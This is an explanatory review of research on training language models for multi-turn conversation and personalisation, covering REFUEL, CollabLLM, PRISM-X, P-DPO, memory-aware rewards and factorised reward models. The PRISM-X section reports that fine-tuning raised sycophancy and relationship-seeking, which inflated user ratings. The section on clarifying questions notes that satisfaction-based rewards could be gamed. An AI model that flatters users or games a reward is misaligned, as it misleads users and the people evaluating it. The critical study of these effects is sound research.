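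| Source of earlier turns | Replies trained | First turn | Turns 2–4 | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last only | 60.0% | 49.7% | 48.4% |
| Dataset | Any turn, scored at the end | 58.3% | 52.7% | 54.6% |
| Model's own conversations | Last only | 55.2% | 52.7% | 57.8% |
| Model's own conversations | Any turn, scored at the end (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 56.5% | 58.6% |

Each repair helped on its own in the later turns, and combining them worked best in the middle turns. The standard method was the strongest on the first turn but no better than the original model by the fifth. With 500 conversations, a win rate at a single turn has a standard error of about 2 points, so the ten-point gap on the fifth turn is probably real, but the 0.8-point gap between the last two rows could easily be chance. REFUEL's apparent loss on the first turn suggests that planning ahead may make the first reply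 worse, which would affect users who ask only one question.

In a second test, the user's messages came from real conversations in Anthropic's dataset. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons and the standard method won 79.6%. A smaller gap is expected because these messages were fixed in advance and didn't depend on what the model wrote.

### CollabLLM's look ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score each reply by simulating what happens after it. The multiturn-aware reward for a reply m, given the conversation so far t and the user's goal g, is

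$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid t,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^{*}(t\cup\{m\}\cup f\mid g)\big]$$

where f is a possible continuation and R* scores the resulting conversation. R* adds up success at the task, an AI rater's score for how engaging the conversation is, and a penalty for the amount of text that the user has to read and write. Unlike the double-turn rule, this charges for a needless question. GPT-4o-mini played the user. To limit the cost, the simulation usually ran only a few turns ahead, and two turns gave a good balance between cost and results.

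In one CollabLLM example, a user asked for code that splits a text file into words. A standard model wrote the code immediately, but it also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM first asked about the details. An AI rater judging immediate helpfulness preferred the standard model's reply, while the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for CollabLLM's questions. On a simulated document-editing task, rewards that looked one to three turns ahead also worked better than a reward with the same components but no look-ahead.

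Wu and colleagues then tested the model with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant spent at least eight turns writing a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the Llama model it started from, or that Llama model instructed to ask questions. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Participants also finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with the model instructed to ask questions, which one participant found "very redundant".

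However, the study had no assistant trained on single-turn rewards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from looking ahead and how much from extra training on similar tasks. CollabLLM also sometimes asked unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

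### Longer prompts with the same kind of label

A cheaper idea is to keep ordinary labels and put more conversations in the prompts. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, measured how much models suffer from a conversation in the first place. They gave each model the same request twice, once by itself and once after several related exchanges, and had GPT-4.1 compare the two answers. A score of 50% means that the earlier conversation did no harm. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2%, GPT-5.2 47.6% and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 38.9%. A small Qwen model scored 53.2%, so the loss isn't inevitable. (Some of it may be harmless. A model that avoids repeating what it has already told the user could lose to its own fuller answer.)

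They then added synthetic conversations to Olmo 3's training. To make each one, they took an existing prompt, had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases or related questions, and placed these before the original prompt as earlier turns.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Score against its own single-turn answers | Instruction-following | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, original data | 30.1% | 81.3 | 66.7 |
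| Imitation, 10,000 conversations added | 42.9% | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| DPO, single-turn data only | 35.0% | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO, 10,000 conversations added | 41.2% | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO, 20,000 conversations added | 44.2% | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Half of the methods for making conversations in the last row had a model talk to itself. In DPO, the additions closed more than half of the gap to 50% with almost no side effects, though they made up only a small part of the preference data, less than 5% in some cases. Adding them in the imitation stage lowered scores on both of the other tests by about five points.

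In these conversations, the preferred final reply came from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, and no one judged how the conversations turned out. A large part of the multi-turn problem may therefore be too little training on long prompts, which developers can fix without labels for whole conversations.

The narrow gain that He and colleagues got from multi-turn prompts was 0.7 points on the second-turn questions of MT-Bench, which scores replies out of ten. They call this marginal, which seems a little harsh, since all their recommended changes to preference data together raised the overall score by about as much, from 6.51 to 7.23. They also point out that current benchmarks give little weight to multi-turn ability. Anyone who wants a better score on the usual tests therefore has little reason to collect conversations. Like Graf and colleagues, they varied the prompts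 but kept labels for single replies, so their result isn't evidence against scoring the outcome of a conversation.

### Simulated users who are too cooperative

Almost everything above depends on a language model playing the user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues tested whether the choice of simulated user in training makes a difference to real users. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, with the same AI raters scoring whole conversations, and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model instructed to role-play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to OpenAI's chatbots.

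With its own role-playing partner, the first assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In front of people, the improvement vanished. In a study with 283 participants, each of whom saw replies from two assistants side by side while writing a short text, the results were:

- The assistant trained with the role-player beat the untrained one 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.
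- The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the untrained one 58% of the time.
- The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the role-player 57% of the time.

Suh and colleagues blame the role-player's tidy, cooperative messages. Real users leave things out, change the subject and get annoyed, and an assistant that has never met this behaviour doesn't learn to handle it. On WildBench's real user requests, giving the role-player various personalities helped somewhat, but a bigger model in the role made no significant difference. (Whether a simulated user can judge replies as accurately as it can provoke them is a separate matter.)

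The best evidence against conversation-level training is in their appendix, where they trained one more assistant the ordinary way, by scoring single replies to real conversation histories. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained with a role-player, winning 57% to 63% of comparisons, and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned user. Scoring single replies to real histories therefore worked better there than scoring whole conversations that were unrealistic. But WildBench favours single-turn training, because it also asks for one reply to a fixed history. In full conversations with five simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored higher, though only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

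CollabLLM's success with people is puzzling, since it was also trained with a role-player. The two studies used similar writing tasks, but CollabLLM was a larger model trained specifically on documents, and its reward counted task success and reading time. The tests also differed. Wu and colleagues asked for ratings every three turns and at the end, while Suh and colleagues had participants pick a reply at every turn, before seeing where it led. This single-turn comparison could disadvantage a good clarifying question for the reason the football example illustrates.

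Neither study had people compare conversation-level training with single-turn training, so the direct evidence that the former is better comes from AI raters and automatic scores. A human test would be expensive. Suh and colleagues' participants took a median of 78 seconds to write a message and 128 seconds to choose between two replies. At that pace, someone comparing two separate five-turn conversations would spend 13 minutes just writing, enough time to judge six ready-made pairs of replies. (The follow-up messages that people send to deployed chatbots cost nothing extra to collect, but they are harder to interpret.)

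### What clarifying questions do to people

Even a real user's rating at the end of a conversation may not measure how well the conversation went. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (November 2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, with an AI assistant. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement.

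The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes, and more often accepted recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust wouldn't have revealed the change.

Participants were more likely to miss and accept a mistake when it was related to a question the assistant had asked than when it was in a part of the decision that no question had covered. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the participant wanted to install it personally or have someone else do it. A recommendation might then include an installer, as requested, but schedule the work too late.

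Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of mistakes in advance, so their experiment doesn't show that clarifying questions leave people worse off overall. Questions may prevent more errors than they hide. The recommendations after the questions were also better tailored to the participant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable reply.

The result creates a problem for conversation-level labels based on satisfaction, because a model trained on them could earn a higher reward by asking questions even if its answers got no better. Zhang, Knox and Choi's labels avoid this by checking the final answer, and so does the task-success part of CollabLLM's reward, but both need a known right answer. For a request like help with a difficult letter, the person's satisfaction may be the only thing to check.

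### Conversational skill and individual taste

A model can partly personalise its replies by asking a good question. If Ruth and Omar both ask about freezing rice, a model could ask each of them whether they want the short version or the details, then reply accordingly. The football scores of 0.5 and 1.0 match those in Brodkey and colleagues' example of two types of user, where a model scored 1 only if it knew the user's type. By asking the clarifying question, the model gets that information from the user during the conversation, so the training data doesn't need to contain it.

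Asking questions works when people know what they want and don't mind being asked. Ruth, with the pot in her hand, might find the question more annoying than a long answer. The model would also have to ask again the next time she wants help with leftovers, because it learned a skill it uses with everybody and didn't learn anything about her. Shani and colleagues' teacher can likewise discover during a lesson that a student prefers discussion to lectures, but it won't remember that in the next lesson, even with the same student.

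Conversation-level labels can also be as anonymous as labels for single replies. If Ruth prefers the shorter of two conversations and Omar the longer, pooling their votes produces the same 50/50 split as before, with the same three possible explanations. REFUEL used a single reward model for all users. CollabLLM simulated users with different goals but scored all their conversations by the same rules.

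A model can get better at long conversations without learning what individual users want, and vice versa. It could become much better at long conversations even if all its users had identical tastes. A dataset of single-turn comparisons that identifies its annotators, such as Community Alignment, could show that one person nearly always picks the shorter reply without containing any judgement of how a conversation ended. None of these training experiments gave the model a user's earlier conversations, so their gains are evidence that it became better at conversation, but not that it learned what a particular person likes.

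## Experiments in which real users judge personalised models

To find out whether a model has learned what a particular person likes, researchers have to ask that person. Few have done so, because they need a dataset that records who made each judgement and a way to bring the same people back. The largest attempt is a pair of studies, PRISM and PRISM-X, two years apart.

### PRISM and its 1,500 profiles

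For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific in late 2023 to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background, values and chatbot use, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. Of these, 1,396 then talked to models, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived.

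Up to four different models, drawn from a pool of 21, replied to the first message in each conversation. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to rate at each later turn. The dataset contains 68,371 rated replies, about 49 per person, and a pseudonymous ID links each rating to the participant's profile.

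PRISM therefore keeps the individual in the data, but it does less to capture the later conversation or the replies users were never shown. Participants commented on each conversation at the end, but their ratings at every turn still judged the next reply. After the first turn, both replies came from the same model, and their scores were closer together. The researchers also told every model to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. This limit ruled out replies like the full page on freezing rice that Omar wanted.

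The ratings suggest that people want different models. In the US sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it was among the four on offer, though some of its losses must reflect differences in topic and people's inconsistent choices. Kirk and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one model to satisfy everyone. In the survey, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

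### Turning a person into ten vectors

Training on pooled ratings relies on an assumption that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call preference uniformity:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Here u is the user, and the equation means that knowing who is asking doesn't change the chance of each choice. Suppose 70% of users always pick the short reply and 30% always pick the long one. The pooled estimate is a 0.7 chance of picking the short reply, which is too low by 0.3 for the majority and too high by 0.7 for the minority.

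Li and colleagues instead give the language model a second input, called a user embedding. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The user embedding is a short run of extra vectors that the system places in front of the prompt and that don't correspond to actual words. Training adjusts Ruth's vectors until the model's replies fit her choices. All users share the rest of the model, so the developer doesn't have to store a separate model for each person.

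In the version used for PRISM-X, each embedding contains ten vectors and is a weighted mix of components that all users share:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,V_k$$

Each V_k is a set of ten vectors, and w_{u,k} is its weight in user u's embedding. The model learns the shared components from everyone's ratings, so it only has to learn K weights from Ruth's own.

The training loss is a personalised form of DPO, called P-DPO. Write the margin by which the model favours the preferred reply, when it has user u's embedding, as

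$$m_\theta(u) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Then the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l,\,u)\sim D}\big[\alpha\log\sigma(m_\theta(u)) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m_\theta(u_0))\big]$$

where u₀ is a generic user and α, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two terms. The first term fits the person who made the choice. The second trains a generic embedding on everyone's choices, which the system uses for strangers.

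Ruth's and Omar's records conflict, so the best ordinary DPO can do is a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69 on each. With P-DPO, their separate embeddings can let the model learn opposite preferences for them. If the model reaches a margin of 2 for each of them while the generic margin stays at 0, and α = 0.5, the loss on each record is 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.41.

### Four models, judged blind

In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, to compare four models:

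- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it
- a pooled model, the same Llama after ordinary DPO on all the PRISM ratings
- a personalised model, the same Llama after P-DPO, with the participant's own embedding
- a prompted model, an unmodified Llama with a description of the participant in its instructions.

Each participant randomly received one of four versions of the prompted model. The model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its description of the participant contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's PRISM conversations and ratings.

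Each participant did four rounds. They typed a message, saw a reply from each model without knowing which was which, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a week's subscription. Three of the rounds used PRISM's conversation types, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which the original study hadn't covered.

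| Model | Favourite first reply | Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | Rating, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but pooled training accounts for three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. The personalised model was rated 1.46 points higher than the pooled model, a statistically significant difference. In the rounds where one of these two models gave the favourite first reply, it was the personalised one 53% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The difference in how users ranked the two models after full conversations was well within the range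 expected by chance.

Even the 1.46-point gap may not accurately measure what individual data adds. The pooled training data included the 530 people's own ratings, so the pooled model had already learned something from them. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a pooled model can personalise a little from the prompt, because different people ask about different things. Both effects would make the gap too small. On the other hand, P-DPO and DPO are different training procedures, and one might produce slightly better replies for everybody. Showing some participants replies generated with a stranger's embedding would have settled that, but none of the four models used one.

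The poor overall result for prompting comes mostly from the demographic descriptions. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the four versions as minimal and mostly report them together, but the average rating was 52 with demographic facts and 59 with the fuller profile. The personalised model averaged 65, which puts the generic model at about 59, so the fuller profile left ratings roughly unchanged. Kirk and colleagues caution that their prompts weren't optimised and that prompting probably works better with the strongest models.

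Participants also picked the reply that felt most personalised to them. This was also their favourite reply 79% of the time, and the four models ranked in the same order on both questions. The prompted model, which had a written description of the participant, came last. People seem to call a reply personal when they like it, so asking users how personalised a chatbot feels isn't a good test of whether it has any information about them.

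### What people were rewarding

Much of the fine-tuned models' advantage came from writing longer replies. First replies averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the generic one, and 355 from the two fine-tuned ones. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the favourite. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters would multiply their odds by 1.25 relative to the generic model. The actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which would multiply its odds by 0.82, and the actual figure was 0.80.

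In Kirk and colleagues' regressions, which held reply length constant, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, the pooled model lost much more of its advantage, and the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The two fine-tuned models wrote first replies of about the same length, so length doesn't explain the gap between them. This is some evidence that the embeddings contain information about individuals.

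Fine-tuning also changed the models' manner. GPT-5.4 graded the replies on 1–10 scales, and the fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. Among replies of equal length, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher for each additional point of specificity, 2.3 higher for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 higher for each point of relationship-seeking.

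Multiplying these out gives roughly 2.2 rating points for the increase in specificity and 1.8 for the increases in sycophancy and relationship-seeking combined. The calculation is rough and based on correlations, but it suggests that flattery and friendliness raised ratings about as much as individual tailoring did. PRISM's participants had judged replies to their own messages, which might encourage sycophancy. An hour-long experiment also can't show whether participants would be glad of the result after a few months.

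### Choices, behaviour and principles

Participants' stated preferences were a poor guide to their behaviour. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each model. The top model by these measures matched the top model by ratings, rankings or price bids only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance among four models. Ratings and price bids agreed with each other 72% of the time.

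The behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal the true preference. People may write more to a model because they enjoy it or because it keeps misunderstanding them, and participants were told to talk to every model enough to form an opinion. The stated preferences were also inconsistent. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69% of rounds, although they gave both judgements about the same conversations within minutes.

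Participants' general principles for how an AI model should behave lasted much longer. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots every day rose from 5% to 32%. About 47% edited their text when invited to, typically changing around 120 characters. A wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

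The 92% figure is probably too high, because people can easily agree with their own old answers when they see them. Many of the principles, such as being honest and polite, are also shared by nearly everybody. Someone can want honesty for two years without having a stable opinion about which of two honest replies is better.

Participants found it much more acceptable for a chatbot to personalise its responses by learning from their ratings or written instructions (an average of 74 out of 100) than by gathering information in the background, such as by using their demographics or tracking their facial expressions (53). Learning from their full chat history fell in between. Participants thought it was useful but felt it gave them less control.

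### Replies that use a person's own memories

The memory features of commercial assistants depend on chat history. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, tested whether people prefer replies that use it. The study analysed judgements from 87 people. They had run a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to extract a profile and a list of recent queries, and had added things that had happened to them in the past month.

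For each query, the system found nine stored memories with similar wording or meaning. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered twice, once with the memories and once without. Participants saw both replies and picked the one they would prefer to receive. The researchers also varied how strongly they encouraged the model to use the memories.

| Instructions and model | Preferred the reply with memories | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
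|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious use | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary use | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive use | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary use, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary use, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary use, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

(No weighted average of the last three rows gives the figures for ordinary use, so they apparently come from different subsets of the data.)

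There were 821 judgements in all. If each set of instructions had about a third of them, the 3-point gap under ordinary use has a standard error of more than 5 points, so it can't be distinguished from chance. The 15-point loss under aggressive use is probably real.

Two of the examples show what goes right and wrong. One person asked whether to watch "them" all at once or over several evenings. Without memories, the model couldn't identify "them" and gave general advice about films. With memories, it identified "them" as a Spider-Man trilogy and suggested one film a night, which the person slightly preferred. Another person asked when to block out time for finishing a presentation. The version with memories scheduled the main work for noon, because a stored note listed that as the person's most productive time. The person much preferred the version without memories. They didn't explain why,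 but the memory changed little except the hour, and the other reply had a more detailed plan.

For each person, an AI rater looked at 100 candidate pairs of replies and kept the 15 where the memories made the most difference. The tie therefore applies to queries where memory changes the reply a lot. For the other queries, the two replies may have been so alike that the choice hardly mattered. The selection could also have favoured replies that used the memories too conspicuously, which would count against those replies.

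In the study's retest, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, which limits how well any personalised system can predict what they will choose. If a person's repeated choices are independent, a system that always knew which of two replies they usually prefer would match their next choice only 68% to 80% of the time, depending on how much the strength of people's preferences varies. The estimate is rough because only ten people took the retest, and the figure would presumably be lower for pairs of replies that differ less.

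*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a longer Google DeepMind study, also found that people notice personalisation without valuing the replies more. In the experiment, 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's model remembered the earlier conversations, another group's had a profile from a long survey, and the third group's had neither. The first two groups rated their model as much more personalised than the third group did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, but they didn't find it more useful, competent or appropriate.

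On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the model's advice than the control group. The memory group's model had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise probably caused the difference. Akbulut and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations. PRISM-X's 1.46-point advantage is about 0.07 by a similar measure, so an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected here.

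### Bigger wins in smaller tests

Some methods have done much better with real people. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people preferred its personalised replies 70% of the time. The method, few-shot preference optimisation, puts a handful of the user's earlier choices into the prompt, such as a quiet birthday dinner over a rooftop party, and trains the model to answer new questions accordingly. The training data consisted of more than a million synthetic preferences from invented users.

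In the human test, 50 people recruited through Prolific first labelled some pairs of replies, then compared FSPO's answers with another model's on 11 new questions. FSPO won 68% of comparisons with the Llama 3.2 3B model it started from, and 72% with a version of that model trained to imitate the varied replies in the same dataset. Its combined win rate was 70%.

Neither opponent had been trained on pooled preferences. In PRISM-X, personalisation looked modest when compared with a model that had. Singh and colleagues did test ordinary preference training, but with simulated users. IPO, a method related to DPO, beat the starting model 72.4% of the time, apparently without using any of the user's examples, and FSPO beat it 82.6% of the time. So roughly two thirds of the gain above 50% came without individual information, close to the three quarters in PRISM-X.

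The choice of questions also matters. Singh and colleagues avoided politics and values and asked for recommendations on which tastes obviously differ, such as a new hobby or a weekend plan. An introvert and a party-goer want different answers, and a few earlier choices are enough to tell them apart. By contrast, two thirds of PRISM's conversation types were about values and controversies, and a person's views on immigration may be of little use in predicting which 50-word reply they will like.

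Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, got a similar result with a stronger starting model. They give each user a reward that is a weighted sum of shared scores:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Each φ_j is a score that the system learned from many people's choices, and λ_{u,j} is the weight user u gives it. For a new user, the system only has to estimate the J weights. To do this quickly, it chooses the pairs of replies that should reveal the most about them, instead of waiting for the user's own questions. After 15 comparisons each, 28 volunteers preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Again, the test included no pooled model, so some of this preference could be due to a general improvement that everyone would have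 liked.

### Two readings of a small gain

One explanation for PRISM-X's result is that individual differences matter little for most requests. People mostly want the same things from a reply (that it is accurate, specific and long enough), and pooled ratings can teach a model to provide them. The fine-tuned models' advantage over the generic model was about the same for every type of conversation, even though PRISM steered people towards subjects on which they disagree. The five-day experiment also fits this explanation, at least for relationship advice.

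The other explanation is that differences matter but the data and methods capture them poorly. PRISM has about 49 ratings per person, all of short replies from 2023 models on topics that each person chose. If people are as inconsistent in those ratings as they were in the memory retest, 49 is not many to learn someone's taste from. The first replies in PRISM-X were also only about 50 or 60 words long, so Ruth and Omar's disagreement over whether a reply should be two lines or a full page could hardly have come up.

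*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) provides direct evidence that models handle personal information badly. Models extracted facts about people from real chat logs, and many of the facts were wrong or overstated. In one case, a single request for a translation became a note that the user was learning French. Models then judged 40–60% of the facts relevant to a new prompt, while human annotators judged about 20% relevant. Even when the models received only the facts that most annotators had marked as relevant, the annotators found 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than generic ones.

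Those annotators weren't the people in the chat logs, so they had to guess what a stranger would like, as InstructGPT's contractors did. The memory study used people's own queries and memories, but its results also depended on the method. Cautious instructions did better than aggressive ones, and people preferred responses that used memory with some models but not with others. That the choice of model mattered so much suggests that personal information had at least some relevance.

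Poor use of the information looks like a large part of the problem with memory. For fine-tuning on ratings, the evidence doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. PRISM-X's base model had 8 billion parameters and was far behind the best models even in 2025. A weak model has many general faults that pooled training can fix, so the share of the improvement that comes from personalisation could look small. A much stronger model might have fewer of these faults and might also make better use of a description of the user. Or it might already infer most of what it needs from the prompt, which would further reduce the gain from an embedding.

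Short sessions could also hide a benefit. A participant who talks to each of four models for a few minutes has little chance to notice that one of them doesn't need things explained again. Knowing a user may help mainly by sparing them these repeated explanations over weeks of similar requests. Five days of advice sessions didn't reveal this benefit, but each day had a new assigned topic, so there was less to carry over than when someone returns to the same task every day.

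## Tests that replace the user with an AI rater or a simulated user

Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually test personalisation methods on simulated users rather than people. Many of these tests check only whether a personalised reward model can predict which of two existing replies the user will pick. Such a model takes information about the user as an input, along with the prompt and response.

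### Inferring a user from a few choices

In a factorised reward like Shenfeld and colleagues', users differ only in their weights on a set of shared scores. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, estimate those weights from a handful of comparisons without any further training:

1. **Read each comparison.** A language model turns the chosen and rejected replies into vectors. A small network converts these into a location μᵢ in a space of possible tastes, with a spread σᵢ for how uncertain that location is.
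2. **Combine the comparisons.** The user's location is an average that gives more weight to the clearer choices:

$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

3. **Match the user to the shared dimensions.** Each of the K shared preference dimensions has its own location and spread in the same space. If d is the distance between user u and dimension k, counting differences in both location and spread, and κ is a constant, the user's weight on that dimension is

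$$w_{u,k}=\frac{\exp(-d_{u,k}^2/\kappa)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d_{u,j}^2/\kappa)}$$

4. **Score the reply.** Each dimension gives the reply a learned score, and the user's score is their weighted sum, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' formula.

Suppose one axis of the space runs from liking long replies (−1) to liking short ones (+1). Ruth's first choice clearly favours a short reply, so the network places it at +1 with a spread of 0.5. Her second choice weakly favours a long reply, so the network places it at −0.5 with a spread of 1. The first choice has half the spread and therefore counts four times as much, which puts Ruth at (4 × 1 − 1 × 0.5)/5 = 0.7.

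Suppose there are two shared dimensions, brevity and detail, although in practice training finds the dimensions and nobody names them. The two-line reply about rice scores 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, and the full-page reply scores 0 and 2. If Ruth's weights are 0.9 for brevity and 0.1 for detail, her scores are 1.8 for the short reply and 0.2 for the long one. If Omar's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, his scores are 0.4 and 1.6. The model can rank the same two replies in opposite orders for Ruth and Omar, which an ordinary reward model can't do.

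One weakness is that the formula for the user's spread ignores whether the comparisons agree. The spread shrinks with every new comparison, so a user who wavers between long and short replies can look like one who firmly prefers medium ones.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with a single reward model shared by all users. The table shows how often each predicted the user's choice. TL;DR is a dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts.

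| Test set | Users | One shared reward model | Factorised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | Simulated | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per user | Real | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | Real | 60.1% | 61.8% |

Personalisation cut errors by about half for simulated users and by about 5% for real users. On PRISM, two rival personalised methods did no better than the shared model.

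A simpler approach is to put the user's earlier comparisons in the reward model's prompt, with each reply labelled as chosen or rejected. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained models to use such examples and then swapped the labels. If the swap makes Ruth appear to reject short replies, a model that had correctly predicted she would pick a short one should usually change its prediction. On average, the models kept their original prediction 86% of the time.

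The examples did affect the models' predictions. On one test set, including them raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. But its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%, so it had probably learned to use something in the histories other than the preference labels, such as which questions the user had asked. Wang and colleagues' alternative turns each comparison into a small change to the model's weights, and swapping the labels reverses that change. This version changed its prediction after 78% of swaps and was 75% accurate on new pairs from the same test set. All these models had about a billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may use the examples better.

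### How test sets invent their users

UF-P-2, the test set behind those accuracy figures, has no real users. It and the related UF-P-4 use GPT-4's four ratings of each answer in UltraFeedback, and create each "user" by weighting those ratings differently. One user might always pick the answer that GPT-4 rated as more honest, and another the one it rated as more helpful.

PersonalLLM uses existing reward models in place of human ratings. Each simulated user has a set of weights and picks the reply with the higher weighted sum of the reward models' scores. Factorised reward models use the same formula, and they assume that one set of weights over shared dimensions can describe a user's preferences. This is true of the simulated users by construction, but nobody has shown that it is true of real people. A person might want two lines about rice and two pages about their mortgage, and a single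 set of weights can capture this only if one of the shared dimensions happens to reflect both preferences.

Simulated users of this kind also never choose against their usual taste. If a real person does so 20% of the time, a history of five comparisons has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of containing at least one misleading choice.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and measured how much the users in each dataset disagreed. One of the datasets, P-SOUPS, has simulated users with opposite preferences for expertise, informativeness and style.

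| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | How often the majority's choice matched each user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 81–87% |

Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between methods reached 36%. The best method throughout was a reward-model version of Li and colleagues' user embeddings, which beat training a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%. On TL;DR, all but one of the methods performed about equally well, because the majority's choice already suited everyone fairly well. The exception, which looks up a user's most relevant past comparisons and puts them in the prompt, did little better than guessing on any dataset. (TL;DR may understate how much chatbot users disagree. Its five users were the annotators who had done the most work, and they were all comparing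 summaries.)

The choice of simulated users can therefore largely determine how useful personalisation looks. Even tests with the same name can differ greatly. A shared reward model scored 90% on Lee and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM but 49–50% on Wang and colleagues' version, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

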